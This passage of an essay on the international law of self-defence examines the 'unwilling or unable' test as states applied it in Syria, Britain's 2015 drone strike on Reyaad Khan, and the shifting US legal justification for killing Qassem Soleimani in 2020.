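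Some versions of the neutrality rule are also stricter than the modern test. The San Remo Manual, which naval warfare experts wrote in 1995, sets conditions for using force when a neutral fails to keep a warring state out of its waters. The opposing state must notify the neutral and give it a reasonable time to act. The opposing state may then use force only against a serious and immediate threat, and only if it has no feasible and timely alternative. Britain copied these conditions into its own military manual in 2004. If the test takes its authority from neutrality law, governments arguably should not be able to leave them out.

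### What states told the Security Council about Syria

In the United States' *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014), Ambassador Samantha Power reported that Islamic State was attacking Iraq from safe havens in Syria and that Iraq had asked for help. She wrote that states must be able to defend themselves when a host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop attackers from operating on its soil. Her evidence about Syria was one sentence saying that its government "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". She also reported strikes on the Khorasan Group to address the "terrorist threats" it posed to the United States and its allies, but she described no attack by that group and did not say that one was imminent.

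Three other governments used much the same words. Canada's *Letter dated 31 March 2015 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2015) repeats the general proposition about unwilling or unable governments but does not expressly say that Syria's government was one. Australia (2015) did say so, and inferred it from Syria's "failure to constrain attacks" on Iraq. On that reasoning, any host state fails the test if attacks continue, however hard it tries to stop them.

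Turkey's *Letter dated 24 July 2015 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2015) called Syria "neither capable of nor willing" to prevent the threats. Turkey was the only one of the four to claim that it faced an imminent attack. It cited a bombing that killed 32 people in Suruç four days before the letter and the killing of a Turkish soldier at a border post the day before it.

Germany and Belgium made a narrower argument, based on the Syrian government's loss of control over territory. In a December 2015 letter quoted in *Effective Territorial Control by Non-State* (2017), Germany said that Islamic State had occupied part of Syria over which the government did not "at this time exercise effective control". It argued that states under attack from that area could therefore defend themselves there, "even without the consent" of the Syrian government. Belgium (2016) copied the argument almost word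 for word but left out the phrase about consent.

Outsiders can check whether a government has lost a province much more easily than they can judge whether it is willing to act. The German argument also covers fewer places. If the bomb-maker's group had driven C's government out of the hills, A could use the argument there, but not in the crowded town he returns to, where C's police still patrol.

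Other states relied only on the defence of Iraq. Britain said in its *Identical letters dated 25 November 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014) that it was helping to defend Iraq at Iraq's request. Norway (2016) said the same, adding that the Security Council had called on states to eradicate the safe haven. Iraq could invite its allies into Iraq and ask them to help defend it, but it could not consent on Syria's behalf to bombing in Syria, which leaves a gap in this justification. Corten (2016), in *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test*, also points out that Iraq did not mention Article 51 in its letters or say that it had suffered an armed attack.

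France (2015) cited Article 51 and a "direct and extraordinary threat" to its own security, without explaining why it could act in Syria. Denmark cited Article 51 and the Security Council's resolution, according to Security Council Report (2016). States that wrote such letters may have been claiming a broader right to use force than the United States did, although their wording seems more cautious. Corten suggests that Britain and France seemed to think an attack by an armed group was enough, with no further condition about the host state. If so, they had dropped the only protection that the test gives a host such as Syria.

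### How many states support it?

Published counts of support for the test differ mainly because scholars treat different things as support. Deeks listed 39 cases, over nearly two centuries, in which a state used force in another state without its consent against attacks that came wholly or mainly from an armed group or a third state. Her list is good evidence that states do this. But customary law also requires states to act out of a sense of legal obligation, and she acknowledged that she found no case in which a state clearly said it was following the test for that reason. She also found no case in which a state rejected the test.

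By December 2014, Deeks thought that the campaign in Syria was making the test "less controversial and better settled as doctrine" (quoted in *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test?*, Opinio Juris, 2014). Heller disagreed. In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015), he examined an article that others had cited as proof of consistent practice and found that it named only Britain and the United States as officially endorsing the test. He also objected that Deeks had counted Jordan, Bahrain and other Arab states as supporters merely because they had joined the bombing. Less than three weeks later, in *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), he criticised a scholar for writing that "state practice indicates" the test while citing only Deeks's article.

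Corten made the most systematic count of the states that used the test in the Syrian case. He read the letters sent to the Security Council between August 2014 and January 2016, the records of UN debates, and a selection of statements made elsewhere. He found that, of the fifteen states then bombing Syria, four (the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey) had used the test expressly at the United Nations and Germany had done so implicitly. The Arab members of the coalition had sent no Article 51 letters.

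He doubts that even the four were sincere. Canada's foreign minister had told Parliament in October 2014 that "we do not have any legal authorization in Syria", and nothing obvious had changed by the following March. The reversal looks political, but governments sometimes change their legal opinions. What a state formally tells the Security Council is also usually better evidence of its position than what a minister said earlier in Parliament.

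Deeks and Elena Chachko surveyed states' positions again in October 2016. Deeks, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, described "a growing number of States" that accepted the test. Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, thinks such counting "partly misses the point". Scholars disagree on how to classify Germany, Belgium or Denmark, and he thinks it matters more that states increasingly accept self-defence against attacks for which no state is responsible. A government that accepts this will probably have to ask, when assessing necessity, whether the host state could stop the attacks itself, and would then be applying something like the test, whether or not it used the phrase.

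Objectors are harder to count because few governments have rejected the test by name. In 2014, before the American strikes, Syria warned that military action on its territory without its cooperation would be aggression. It then made no formal protest against the American-led strikes until September 2015, about a year later, when it accused Britain, France and Australia of distorting Article 51. In December 2015, the Arab League condemned Turkey for sending troops into northern Iraq, days after Turkey had told the Security Council that armed groups were threatening it from areas outside Baghdad's control. Corten counts this against the test, though he concedes that the League's legal reasons are hard to determine. The Organization of American States had also condemned Colombia in 2008 for bombing a rebel camp just inside Ecuador.

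### Judging the host

The test lets the attacking state judge whether the host state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Deeks accepts that the victim state will usually have to decide first, with the Security Council reviewing its decision afterwards, and she admits that a claim of unwillingness is easy to make and hard to disprove. When Russia bombed Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002, arguing that Georgia would not suppress them, the United States criticised the strikes, although it used the same test.

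The Syrian case shows how little the test may restrain a government that applies it to an enemy. Syria was fighting Islamic State and had asked other states to coordinate with it. Corten notes that, for political reasons, the United States never sought Syria's consent, and so ignored the first of Deeks's factors. Syria probably could not have cleared the safe havens alone, but that does not explain why nobody asked it to cooperate.

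Corten also objects that the formula does not appear in any treaty or in the case law of the International Court of Justice, which had left open whether a state may defend itself against an armed group acting without a state's help. Deriving the test from necessity does not fully answer him, because necessity limits a right of self-defence that already exists. If an attack by an armed group gives the victim state no right to use force in the host's territory, the host's weakness cannot create one.

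The "unable" half of the test is harder to justify. A government that shelters an armed group shares the blame for what the group does, and Ohlin (2022) argues that this culpability can justify infringing its sovereignty. A government too weak to act has done nothing comparable. In that case, he suggests, the victim state and the host state may have equal rights against each other. The host could then lawfully shoot down aircraft that the victim had lawfully sent, which would be an uncomfortable result. Just Security also challenges supporters of the test to explain what becomes of the host's own right of self-defence.

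Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, would drop the "unable" half of the test. She expects armed groups to acquire weapons that use artificial intelligence and the poorest states to be least able to stop them, so the test would expose those states to more and more foreign strikes.

The answer to all these objections is that the victim cannot be left without a remedy. Deeks considers a rule under which A could act only if C had helped the group, and predicts that states would ignore it. She also considers letting A act only if C had failed to make a reasonable effort, and perhaps making C pay for the damage. But a poor state could make every effort and still fail, and might be unable to pay, leaving A with neither protection nor compensation. This argument is persuasive when people are dying in a series of attacks, but less so when the group has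 not yet attacked. Deeks does not claim otherwise; she sets aside the debate about imminence by assuming that the group has already carried out an armed attack and is about to carry out more.

### Both doctrines at once

Governments have not kept to that assumption. Contextual imminence lets A act earlier, and the unwilling or unable test lets A act in C without permission. A government often needs both because, as Egan said in 2016, the question of imminence does not arise if the host state has consented.

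The same facts can also support both claims. If A says that tonight is its last chance to kill the bomb-maker, this counts towards imminence and explains why C could not have acted in time and why A did not ask. If A fears that someone in C's police would warn him, it has a further reason for not asking. A may therefore claim a right to kill one man on C's territory, based on intelligence that C has never seen, even if C has a working government and good relations with A. The United Kingdom's *Letter dated 7 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015) reported an air strike against one man in a vehicle in Syria, a country with which Britain was not at war.

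## How did Britain justify killing Reyaad Khan in 2015?

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone fired a missile at a vehicle near Raqqa, Syria, and killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State. The British government said Khan was directing imminent attacks on Britain and that it had no other way to stop them. It told the Security Council that it was also defending Iraq. Two parliamentary committees later examined the case. Their reports support the claim that Khan was dangerous, but they do not show that any particular attack was about to happen when he died.

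The strike on Khan was Britain's first lethal drone strike on a terrorist target outside a military campaign, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017). Ministers applied something close to Bethlehem's factors to Khan more than a year before Jeremy Wright, the Attorney General, publicly adopted them.

### A strike without a vote

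The missile that killed Khan also killed two other members of Islamic State. *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2016) names them as Ruhul Amin, a Briton, and Abu Ayman al-Belgiki, a Belgian. Nobody had approved Amin's killing in advance, according to The Spectator's *Portrait of the week* (2015).

By a recent convention, British governments let the House of Commons debate military action abroad before it starts, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the Commons rejected a motion that could have led to air strikes on the Syrian government. In September 2014 it approved strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, but said that it did "not endorse UK air strikes in Syria" and that these would need a separate vote. It approved strikes in Syria only on 2 December 2015, more than three months after Khan's death. The lack of a vote probably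 affected how the prime minister, David Cameron, explained the strike on Khan, though it did not make the strike unlawful under international law.

### Defending Britain or defending Iraq

On 7 September, Cameron told the Commons about the strike in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Syria* (2015). He said there was clear evidence that Khan and another Briton, Junaid Hussain, had been planning and directing attacks on Britain. An American strike had killed Hussain on 24 August. Cameron said Britain had no government to work with in that part of Syria and no troops there who could detain Khan, and that nothing suggested Khan would leave. He added that the British strike was "not part of coalition military action against ISIL [Islamic State] in Syria". Harriet Harman, replying for the opposition, asked whether Khan had been an ongoing threat or had been plotting a specific act.

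The United Kingdom wrote to the Security Council the same day. Its letter said that Khan was directing "imminent armed attacks", although Cameron's prepared statement did not use the word "imminent". The letter also said that Islamic State was attacking Iraq and that action against the group in Syria was therefore lawful as collective self-defence of Iraq. Jennifer Gibson of Reprieve, a human rights organisation, objected that "It can't be both explanations." Both can hold, as the lawyer Carl Gardner replied on his blog Head of Legal (2015), because one strike may defend two countries, but each claim depends on its own facts.

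To justify the strike as self-defence, Britain had to show that an attack on Britain was imminent, that it would be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and that killing Khan was necessary to stop it. To justify the strike as defence of Iraq, Britain did not have to show imminence, because Islamic State had been attacking Iraq since 2014. It needed a request from Iraq, which Iraq had made in September 2014, and some reason to think that killing Khan would help to end the attack on Iraq. Orakhelashvili points out in *UK Government’s legal position on UK’s involvement in the Iran crisis* that the International Court of Justice applies the requirement of a request strictly.

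The government said very little about whether killing Khan was necessary to defend Iraq. Cameron had spoken of Khan's plots against Britain and other Western countries. Before the letter became public, Gardner had wondered whether Khan took any part in the fighting in Iraq or only encouraged terrorism in Britain from a computer. In a memorandum of December 2015, the government told Parliament that Britain could use force against Islamic State's members in Syria where this was necessary and proportionate to ending the attack on Iraq. It concluded that the strike on Khan was lawful on this ground too, but did not explain how his death would help Iraq. A government helping to defend an ally does not usually have to justify each target, because the test of necessity applies to the campaign as a whole. But Cameron had said that this strike was not part of the coalition's campaign.

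The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Harman by then chaired, saw nothing inherently contradictory in relying on both rights of self-defence. It did find a "direct contradiction" between Cameron's account and the letter, and when it asked three ministers about the difference, none replied. The committee's explanation was that Cameron needed to show the Commons that he had not ignored its vote on Syria. An emergency strike to protect Britain fell within the exception to the convention. The defence of Iraq was the easier legal argument because it avoided the question of imminence, but a strike in that war would have looked like the action the Commons had declined to endorse.

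The difference also affected which rules governed the killing itself, because outside an armed conflict the stricter standard of human rights law would have applied. Government lawyers wrote in October 2015 that it was "fundamentally mistaken" to place the strike outside an armed conflict, because the war in Iraq had crossed into Syria. The committee accepted this argument, but the argument does not settle whether Britain had a right to use force in Syria.

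### What ministers meant by "imminent"

In its December memorandum, the government gave its fullest explanation of why the threat from Khan was imminent. It said that he had the intent and capability to attack, and that an attack "could have become a reality at any moment and without warning". It added that the strike was the only feasible way to disrupt his plans and that there was no realistic prospect of his leaving Syria. It concluded that the test of imminence was "therefore satisfied". But the lack of other ways to stop Khan bears on whether the strike was necessary, not on how soon he would attack. Akande and Liefländer had criticised Bethlehem for confusing necessity with imminence in the same way. Without those points, the government's argument is that Khan wanted to attack Britain, was able to, and might have done so at any time.

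Ministers' evidence to parliamentary committees did little to clarify the test. Wright told the Commons Justice Committee in September 2015 that the *Caroline* case belonged to a time when a state could judge imminence by the number of troops it "could see on the horizon". Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, told the Joint Committee in December that he did not think a "hard and fast rule" was possible. When Harman asked him whether someone's past actions could make him an ongoing imminent threat, Fallon said that he was not a lawyer, but that an imminent threat "may exist for some period of time, absolutely".

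Britain held a flexible view of imminence before Bethlehem published his principles. In April 2004 Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords that states must be able to act against further imminent terrorist attacks even with "no specific evidence of where such an attack will take place". Bethlehem later used almost the same words in Principle 8, so when Britain endorsed that principle in 2017, it was partly restating its own position. Goldsmith had also said that international law did not permit force against "a threat that is more remote".

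The Joint Committee accepted that the imminence test needed some flexibility, because a terrorist abroad can now communicate instantly with people in Britain. But it noted that the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, may have authorised the strike in May 2015, up to three months before it took place. It feared that a loose enough definition of imminence would make any member of Islamic State anywhere a legitimate target, and asked the government to confirm that plans at a very preparatory stage did not count as imminent.

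In its reply, published in October 2016, the government repeated Goldsmith's 2004 sentence, as quoted in Statewatch's *UK*. It also argued that it could not assess imminence "solely on temporal factors", because it would rarely know exactly where, when and how an attack would come. This shows that a state should not have to know the date of an attack, but not that the attack can be far off. The government called many of the committee's other questions "hypothetical". Just Security's *UK Government's Disappointing Dodge on Drones* found its answer on imminence unsatisfactory. Reprieve said that Britain had adopted the American definition, though Goldsmith's statement shows that Britain was already using much of the wording.

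### The intelligence on Khan

The Joint Committee could not see secret intelligence, but the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament could. It questioned the intelligence agencies in January 2016 and read two assessments of Khan by MI5, the domestic security service, along with 25 of the underlying reports. The committee was "in no doubt" that Khan posed a very serious threat. Over nine months, he and Hussain had encouraged people around the world to carry out attacks, and had supplied bomb-making instructions and possible targets, including the dates and places of public events. The two men had links to some or all of the seven major plots that the authorities thwarted in Britain in 2015, but the published report redacts how many.

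In its second assessment, of July 2015, MI5 said that the authorities had disrupted all of these attacks so far, but that there was a high risk that one would occur before they could intervene. The agencies knew that their coverage of Khan had gaps, and told the committee that "at any day, there could be something that was happening beyond our reach". The committee concluded that the question of imminence centred "not on one specific attack about to take place" but on the fear that a plot might go undetected. That conclusion largely answers the question Harman asked in September 2015. The Spectator reported an alleged plot against commemorations in London on 15 August, but the authorities had thwarted it before the strike.

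The committee also found an unexplained change in the advice. In March 2015 the government's terrorism analysts wrote that killing both Khan and Hussain would significantly disrupt their plots, but that "the death of just one of these individuals would not". By July the assessment considered the effect of killing Khan alone. Perhaps officials expected the Americans to kill Hussain, as they did three days after Khan's death. MI5 had identified and disrupted a large number of extremists purely by watching Khan, and killing him ended that source of intelligence. Raine, in Engelsberg Ideas, describes this as a general problem with anticipatory action, which disrupts a threat but leaves a government less able to see how much of it remains.

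The committee did not see the most important document, the submission sent to the Foreign Secretary on 1 April 2015. The National Security Secretariat, which serves the prime minister, said the submission fell outside the terms Cameron had set for the inquiry. The secretariat also refused material on how the armed forces had chosen the target and weighed the risk to others. As a result, the committee could not say how ministers had decided that the threat was imminent or that it amounted to an armed attack, and could not assure Parliament that it had received the full facts. When Theresa May, Cameron's successor, called an early election, the committee had to accept every deletion the government requested in order to publish before Parliament dissolved, and both MI5 assessments appear as blank pages. Rights and Security International's *Limited accountability* concludes that the report mainly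 shows how limited the committee's powers are.

Wright would not disclose his legal advice, or even the test he had applied. Two parliamentarians, Caroline Lucas and Baroness Jones, threatened to seek judicial review over the government's failure to publish a policy on such killings, but did not begin proceedings. The intelligence committee asked the prime minister to tell Parliament whether the strike had achieved its aims. May's written response to its report, in December 2017, again described the strike as an act of "UK self-defence" (Parallel Parliament, 2017). In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, the Ministry of Defence continued to deny that it had a "policy on targeted killing". The Joint Committee had concluded that the government did have a policy, whatever it was called, of killing suspected terrorists abroad as a last resort, even outside an armed conflict.

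### Was an attack imminent?

Britain's best argument under the *Caroline* formula is that the necessity of self-defence was "instant", even if no particular attack was imminent. Khan could quickly recruit someone and give them a target, the intelligence agencies might not notice, and nobody in Raqqa could arrest him. Each day of delay risked a bombing that Britain could not have stopped.

The published facts make Britain's justification hard to accept. Cameron spoke of "meticulous planning", and said that senior ministers had agreed to act "should the right opportunity arise". A government may plan a strike in case an attack becomes imminent, but something must then happen to make the attack imminent. The public record shows only that the opportunity arose. The authorities had also stopped every plot of Khan's that they knew about, so force was not their only means. The intelligence committee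 replied, correctly, that working only in Britain could not guarantee success, but Webster asked for proof that other means were impracticable or useless. On the published evidence, the strike fails his test.

Britain's case is much stronger under Bethlehem's factors. Khan's record made another attempt very likely and was plainly part of a continuing pattern, and Britain did not need to know the target. It is less clear that the expected attack would have been grave enough to count as an armed attack, since it might have been a single recruit with a homemade bomb. The government relied instead on the scale of Islamic State's whole campaign. The Joint Committee agreed, citing a Security Council resolution of November 2015. But of the five attacks that resolution lists by date, only the June 2015 killing of 30 Britons and others at Sousse, Tunisia, happened before Khan's death.

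The factor about other opportunities gives mixed results. The agencies thought Khan would almost certainly stay in Islamic State's territory. This made an arrest unlikely, but it also suggests that a drone could have found him again in September. The government would answer that the agencies might have lost sight of him or a bomb might have gone off in the meantime.

The most serious objection is that killing Khan could do little to stop the attacks closest to happening. His recruits were elsewhere, and the analysts warned that those he had already instructed might carry on after his death. In the imagined case, by contrast, the bomb-maker was in a farmhouse in the hills with his four recruits, so one missile could stop their attack. Killing Khan was most useful against attacks he had not yet arranged, which were not imminent on the temporal reading.

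A defender of the strike can reply that the two kinds of attack were hardly distinct in Khan's case. If he needed only a few days to turn a stranger into an attacker, a new plot might kill people within the week, and a government that waited for evidence of it would probably act too late. This is a good argument for contextual imminence, but it depends on how long Khan needed. The intelligence committee says it "could be a short period of time", but the published report redacts the figure.

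## Why did the case for killing Soleimani move from imminence to past attacks?

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, near Baghdad airport. President Donald Trump said that Soleimani had been plotting imminent attacks on Americans. Five days later his administration told the Security Council that it had responded to attacks Iran and its allies had carried out, and did not mention imminence. Past attacks were easier to prove, and relying on them avoided the dispute over anticipatory self-defence. But once an attack is over there is nothing left to defend against, so the new argument works only if the separate incidents of the previous half-year formed a single attack that was still going on.

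### From Kirkuk to Baghdad airport

Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad and supports foreign militias. One of these, Kata'ib Hezbollah in Iraq, belonged to the Popular Mobilization Forces, a group of militias that Iraq had made part of its armed forces in 2016. More than 5,000 American troops were in Iraq at its government's invitation to fight Islamic State.

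In November and early December 2019 militias fired rockets at bases housing American troops. On 27 December rockets hit a base near Kirkuk, killing an American contractor and injuring four American service members. The United States blamed Kata'ib Hezbollah and bombed five of its sites in Iraq and Syria on 29 December, reportedly killing 24 people. Two days later a demonstration by the militia and its allies turned violent, and protesters damaged the American embassy in Baghdad.

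At 1.45 a.m. on 3 January (still 2 January in Washington), the drone strike hit two cars near the airport. It killed ten people, among them Soleimani and Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the founder of Kata'ib Hezbollah and deputy leader of the Popular Mobilization Forces. On 8 January Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases housing American and allied troops, and called this self-defence. Soon afterwards Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake, killing all 176 people on board.

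### Two months of explanations

The administration's position on imminence changed several times.

| Date in 2020 | Who | Position on imminence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Pentagon | Soleimani was planning attacks, with no indication of when |
| 3 January | Trump and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo | The attacks were imminent |
| 8 January | Ambassador Kelly Craft, to the Security Council | Not mentioned |
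| Between 8 and 13 January | Trump | Iran was going to attack four American embassies |
| 13 January | Trump | The attack was imminent, but "it doesn't really matter" |
| February | Administration, to Congress | A threat of further attack existed, but past attacks were enough |
| 4 March | Paul Ney, the Pentagon's General Counsel | Imminence was not required |

The US cited both imminence and past attacks from the start. Just Security's *Compilation of States' Reactions to U.S. and Iranian Uses of Force* (2020) reproduces the early statements. In the first, the Pentagon blamed Soleimani for the rocket attacks as well as for new plans. Pompeo said on 3 January, "There was an imminent attack." Two days later, an interviewer asked him whether the justification was the imminent threat or Soleimani's record, and he answered that "it's never one thing".

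Trump's claim that Iran was planning to attack four embassies did the most damage to the argument from imminence. Two days later, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he had never seen any specific intelligence of such a plan. Trump then wrote that imminence did not matter because of Soleimani's "horrible past". This is plainly wrong in law, since self-defence does not allow a state to kill someone for what he has done. The administration's lawyers also turned to the past, but they relied on attacks they attributed to Iran, not on Soleimani's character.

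Craft had already made that case in her Article 51 letter, the *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). She described the strike as a response to "an escalating series of armed attacks in recent months" by Iran and militias it supported. The strike was meant to deter Iran from further attacks and reduce its ability to carry them out. In February, the administration told Congress in its *Notice on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* that the earlier attacks "justified sufficiently" the use of self-defence, although a threat of further attack had existed.

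Ney gave the fullest explanation in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at BYU Law School*. He called the question of imminence "a red herring", a phrase the Attorney General had used in January. He argued that the strike did not require an imminent attack because Iranian attacks "already had occurred and were expected to occur again". He nonetheless repeated the American view that a state may also use force in anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack.

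The case moved to past attacks because the dead contractor and the damaged embassy were public facts, while the claim of an imminent attack rested on intelligence that the administration would not publish and that Esper could not fully support. American law may explain why officials spoke of imminence at all. In its notice to Congress, the administration asserted that the president may use force without congressional approval to protect the country from "an attack or threat of imminent attack", so claiming imminence was useful under domestic law as well as at the United Nations. Waxman's *Did Soleimani Pose an Imminent Threat?* separates the domestic and international legal debates and criticises the administration for "vague and shifting legal rationales".

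### How small attacks can add up

Because only a grave use of force counts as an armed attack, a careful enemy could keep each of its attacks below that level. The accumulation of events theory, as Ahmadifard, Hatami and Azadbakht (2023) describe it, lets the victim add minor incidents together until they reach the threshold. The International Court of Justice has never set out conditions for doing so, but the ordinary rules on armed attacks suggest that the victim must show that

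- the same state or armed group was responsible for all the incidents;
- the incidents belonged to one campaign and were not a run of unrelated clashes;
- they were attacks on the victim itself, or on a state that had asked for its help;
- together they were grave enough to be an armed attack.

The theory that a series of acts can count as one armed attack has respectable support, but the Court has not clearly endorsed it. In *Nicaragua* the judges considered whether border incursions might amount "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and said they had too little information to decide. In *Oil Platforms* they considered the incidents together and found that they did not amount to an armed attack. In the case between Congo and Uganda they said that even if the rebels' attacks were cumulative, Congo was not responsible for them. An article in JUSTICE cites the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein,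 who reads several of the Court's judgments as accepting the theory. That is a reasonable inference, because the judges would have had little reason to consider the incidents together if the law never allowed it. The Leiden group accepted a version of the theory for attacks by armed groups. The U.S. government (2024) relied on a "series of attacks" again when it reported new strikes on Iranian-backed militias. In 2026 its lawyers presented the killing of Soleimani as one episode in a longer conflict with Iran.

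Adding incidents together can show that an attack was grave enough, but not that it is still going on. Suppose state B shells state A's border post once a month for six months, wounding two or three soldiers each time. A week after the sixth shelling, A bombs the guns. This is self-defence if B was going to fire again, but otherwise it is punishment, which lawyers call an armed reprisal and the Charter forbids.

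The difference depends on what B was going to do next, so A has to predict this even when it relies on past attacks. Ney accepted this when he said that more attacks "were expected", but he did not say how soon they had to be or how confident the United States had to be that they would come. His argument therefore returns to the question that imminence was meant to answer, but applies a looser standard.

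There is a good case for loosening the imminence requirement somewhat when B has already attacked A. B's past attacks make a forecast of further ones more reliable, and it would be absurd to make A prove before each new shell that B's gunners were about to fire. But this argument weakens with every month that passes without an attack, and it applies best to force that makes the next attack harder, such as bombing the guns. Ney said the United States needed a military response "to restore deterrence", which is also the usual purpose of a reprisal. A state can want both to weaken its attacker and to deter it, but if deterrence alone is enough to justify force, almost any retaliation will count as self-defence.

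### Did Iran's attacks add up?

Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reviewed Craft's list in *Use of armed drones for targeted killings* (2020) and found no attack that was still under way. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council.

Several items on Craft's list add little to the case for self-defence. In June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an unmanned American surveillance aircraft, which Iran said had entered its airspace and ignored warnings. In July an Iranian drone approached the warship *Boxer*, but Craft herself called this a threat rather than an attack. She also cited attacks on merchant ships and on Saudi Arabia. Callamard replied that the United States was not the target and that none of the countries involved had asked it to use force against Iran on their behalf.

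The rocket attacks in Iraq are a much better basis for self-defence, since they were recent, repeated and aimed at places where Americans served. It is harder to show that Iran was responsible for them. The Pentagon said on 2 January that Soleimani "orchestrated" attacks on bases and approved the one on the embassy. Craft described the militias only as "Qods Force-backed", and under *Nicaragua*, arming or supporting a group is not itself an armed attack. Iran denied responsibility for any attack on the United States by anyone in Iraq. If American intelligence showed that Soleimani had ordered the rockets, the letter to the Security Council was the obvious place to say so.

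The United States had already responded to the deadly attack of 27 December by bombing Kata'ib Hezbollah. Of the incidents on Craft's list, only the violence at the embassy came between that bombing and the drone strike, and Iraq told the Council that it had ended the demonstration peacefully. Just Security's *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations* argues, in a passage Callamard quotes, that when an attack is clearly over "the legal 'clock' resets". The administration might have replied that the campaign was plainly continuing, which is plausible given about two months of rocket attacks. But that argument needed evidence of what would come next, and by then the administration had said that its case did not depend on an imminent attack.

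### An official of one state, killed in another

The Soleimani strike raised a problem that Britain did not face when it killed Reyaad Khan, who belonged to an armed group that no state accepted as its own. Soleimani was a senior Iranian officer, so killing him was a use of force against Iran. Iran's *Letter dated 3 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020) stresses that the Quds Force was "an official branch" of its armed forces. The United States had listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in April 2019, but one state's list does not bind other states or change what Article 51 requires.

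Khan also died in a part of Syria that its government did not control, whereas Soleimani died near Baghdad, in a country that was fighting Islamic State alongside the United States. Iraq had let American troops in to help with that war, and told the Security Council that the strike was an "aggression" and a "flagrant violation" of the terms of their presence. Craft's letter cites Iraq's consent to the presence of American forces but does not explain why the United States could attack Iran's general on Iraqi soil. It also does not mention al-Muhandis, who held an official Iraqi post.

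The United States could have tried to use the unwilling or unable test. Esper said he had repeatedly urged Iraqi leaders to do more to protect American forces, and Iraq had not stopped the rockets. This might have supported action against the militias. Callamard argues that it is less convincing for Soleimani, because his visit to Iraq did not mean that the threat from Iran was located there. If it did, the United States could have bombed him in any country he travelled to. She adds that Iraq had no duty to act against him and that the United States had not consulted Iraq before the strike.

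Another possible argument was that Kata'ib Hezbollah's official status made it part of Iraq's armed forces, so its rockets might count as an Iraqi attack on the United States. Callamard notes this possibility, but American officials did not claim to be defending themselves against Iraq. Such a claim would have been awkward because they relied on the Iraqi government's invitation.

### Callamard's findings and the strike's defenders

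Callamard concluded that the strike violated Article 2(4) and Iraq's sovereignty, because the United States had not shown that an attack was under way or imminent. She also found it an arbitrary killing under human rights law. She considered Iran's missile attack unlawful too, because it was retaliation.

Callamard's finding on human rights law makes imminence matter again, because outside an armed conflict that law allows a killing only to stop an imminent threat to life. Whether that limit applied to the strike on Soleimani depends on whether the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict. Some legal researchers thought they were, because of the attacks in late 2019, and that Soleimani was therefore an enemy combatant. Callamard objected that neither government had said it was at war. She also rejected the theory that the strike itself started a conflict and so made him a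 lawful target, because under that theory any soldier anywhere could become a lawful target.

Other lawyers disagreed with her. The Air Force JAG Corps' *The Killing of Qassem Soleimani*, an article by American military lawyers, tests three legal theories and concludes that Soleimani was a lawful target. The Lowy Institute called her analysis "not particularly convincing" and said she had condemned the strike on Twitter within hours, though her post said only that the killings were probably unlawful. A State Department spokeswoman accused her of "a special kind of intellectual dishonesty", according to the International Bar Association's *UN report*.

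Callamard relies too much on Craft's letter, treating it as the sole basis for judging whether the strike was self-defence. The letter is the best evidence of what the United States claimed, but whether the strike was lawful also depends on the facts. She concedes that secret intelligence might have shown both that Iran controlled the militias and that an attack was imminent, but argues that the United States should then have given the Council a version that protected its sources. That is fair, because the state that uses force has to prove its case.

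### Is necessity the real test?

Oakley, in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that critics of the strike were asking the wrong question. Thomas Oakley, an American army lawyer teaching at West Point, reads Webster's formula as a test of necessity, in which imminence helps to show that force is necessary but is not a separate requirement. He would let a state use force on three conditions:

1. A state or other actor has threatened or committed an armed attack, or something equivalent.
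2. Alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable.
3. Competent intelligence suggests that an armed response is presently required "to protect national security interests".

Oakley's reading of Webster is grammatically sound, and his test is not always permissive. He uses it to criticise John Bolton's 2018 case for attacking North Korea, since later talks showed there had been a choice of means. But the third condition replaces self-defence with national security, a much wider idea. Oakley derives this condition from Webster's reference to the "preservation" of nations, though he admits that governments of the time could use that word to excuse almost any violence. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's 2005 remark about "perceived security interests".

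Oakley argues that a government dishonest enough to invent a necessity could invent an imminent threat just as easily, and that the duty to report to the Security Council should restrain abuse. The first point is true, but a claim that an attack is about to happen is more specific and so easier to disprove, as the embassy story showed. The second is too hopeful. Callamard cites a Harvard study which found that the Council formally responded to only about a tenth of the self-defence claims it received between 1945 and 2018.

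Oakley's test does not clearly justify killing Soleimani either. The United States would still have to show that it needed to kill him that night, and that neither Iraqi help nor better protection for its bases would have been enough to stop the attacks. His death might have disrupted attacks for a time, but the militias still had the rockets to resume them.

### How other states reacted

Most governments expressed concern about escalation and avoided the legal question. Of those that defended the strike as lawful, Israel, Britain, Georgia, Kosovo and Latvia spoke of a right of self-defence or a right to protect citizens. Lithuania was the only one Just Security found that referred to an "imminent threat". Many other American allies showed sympathy by mentioning Iran's past attacks but did not call the strike legal.

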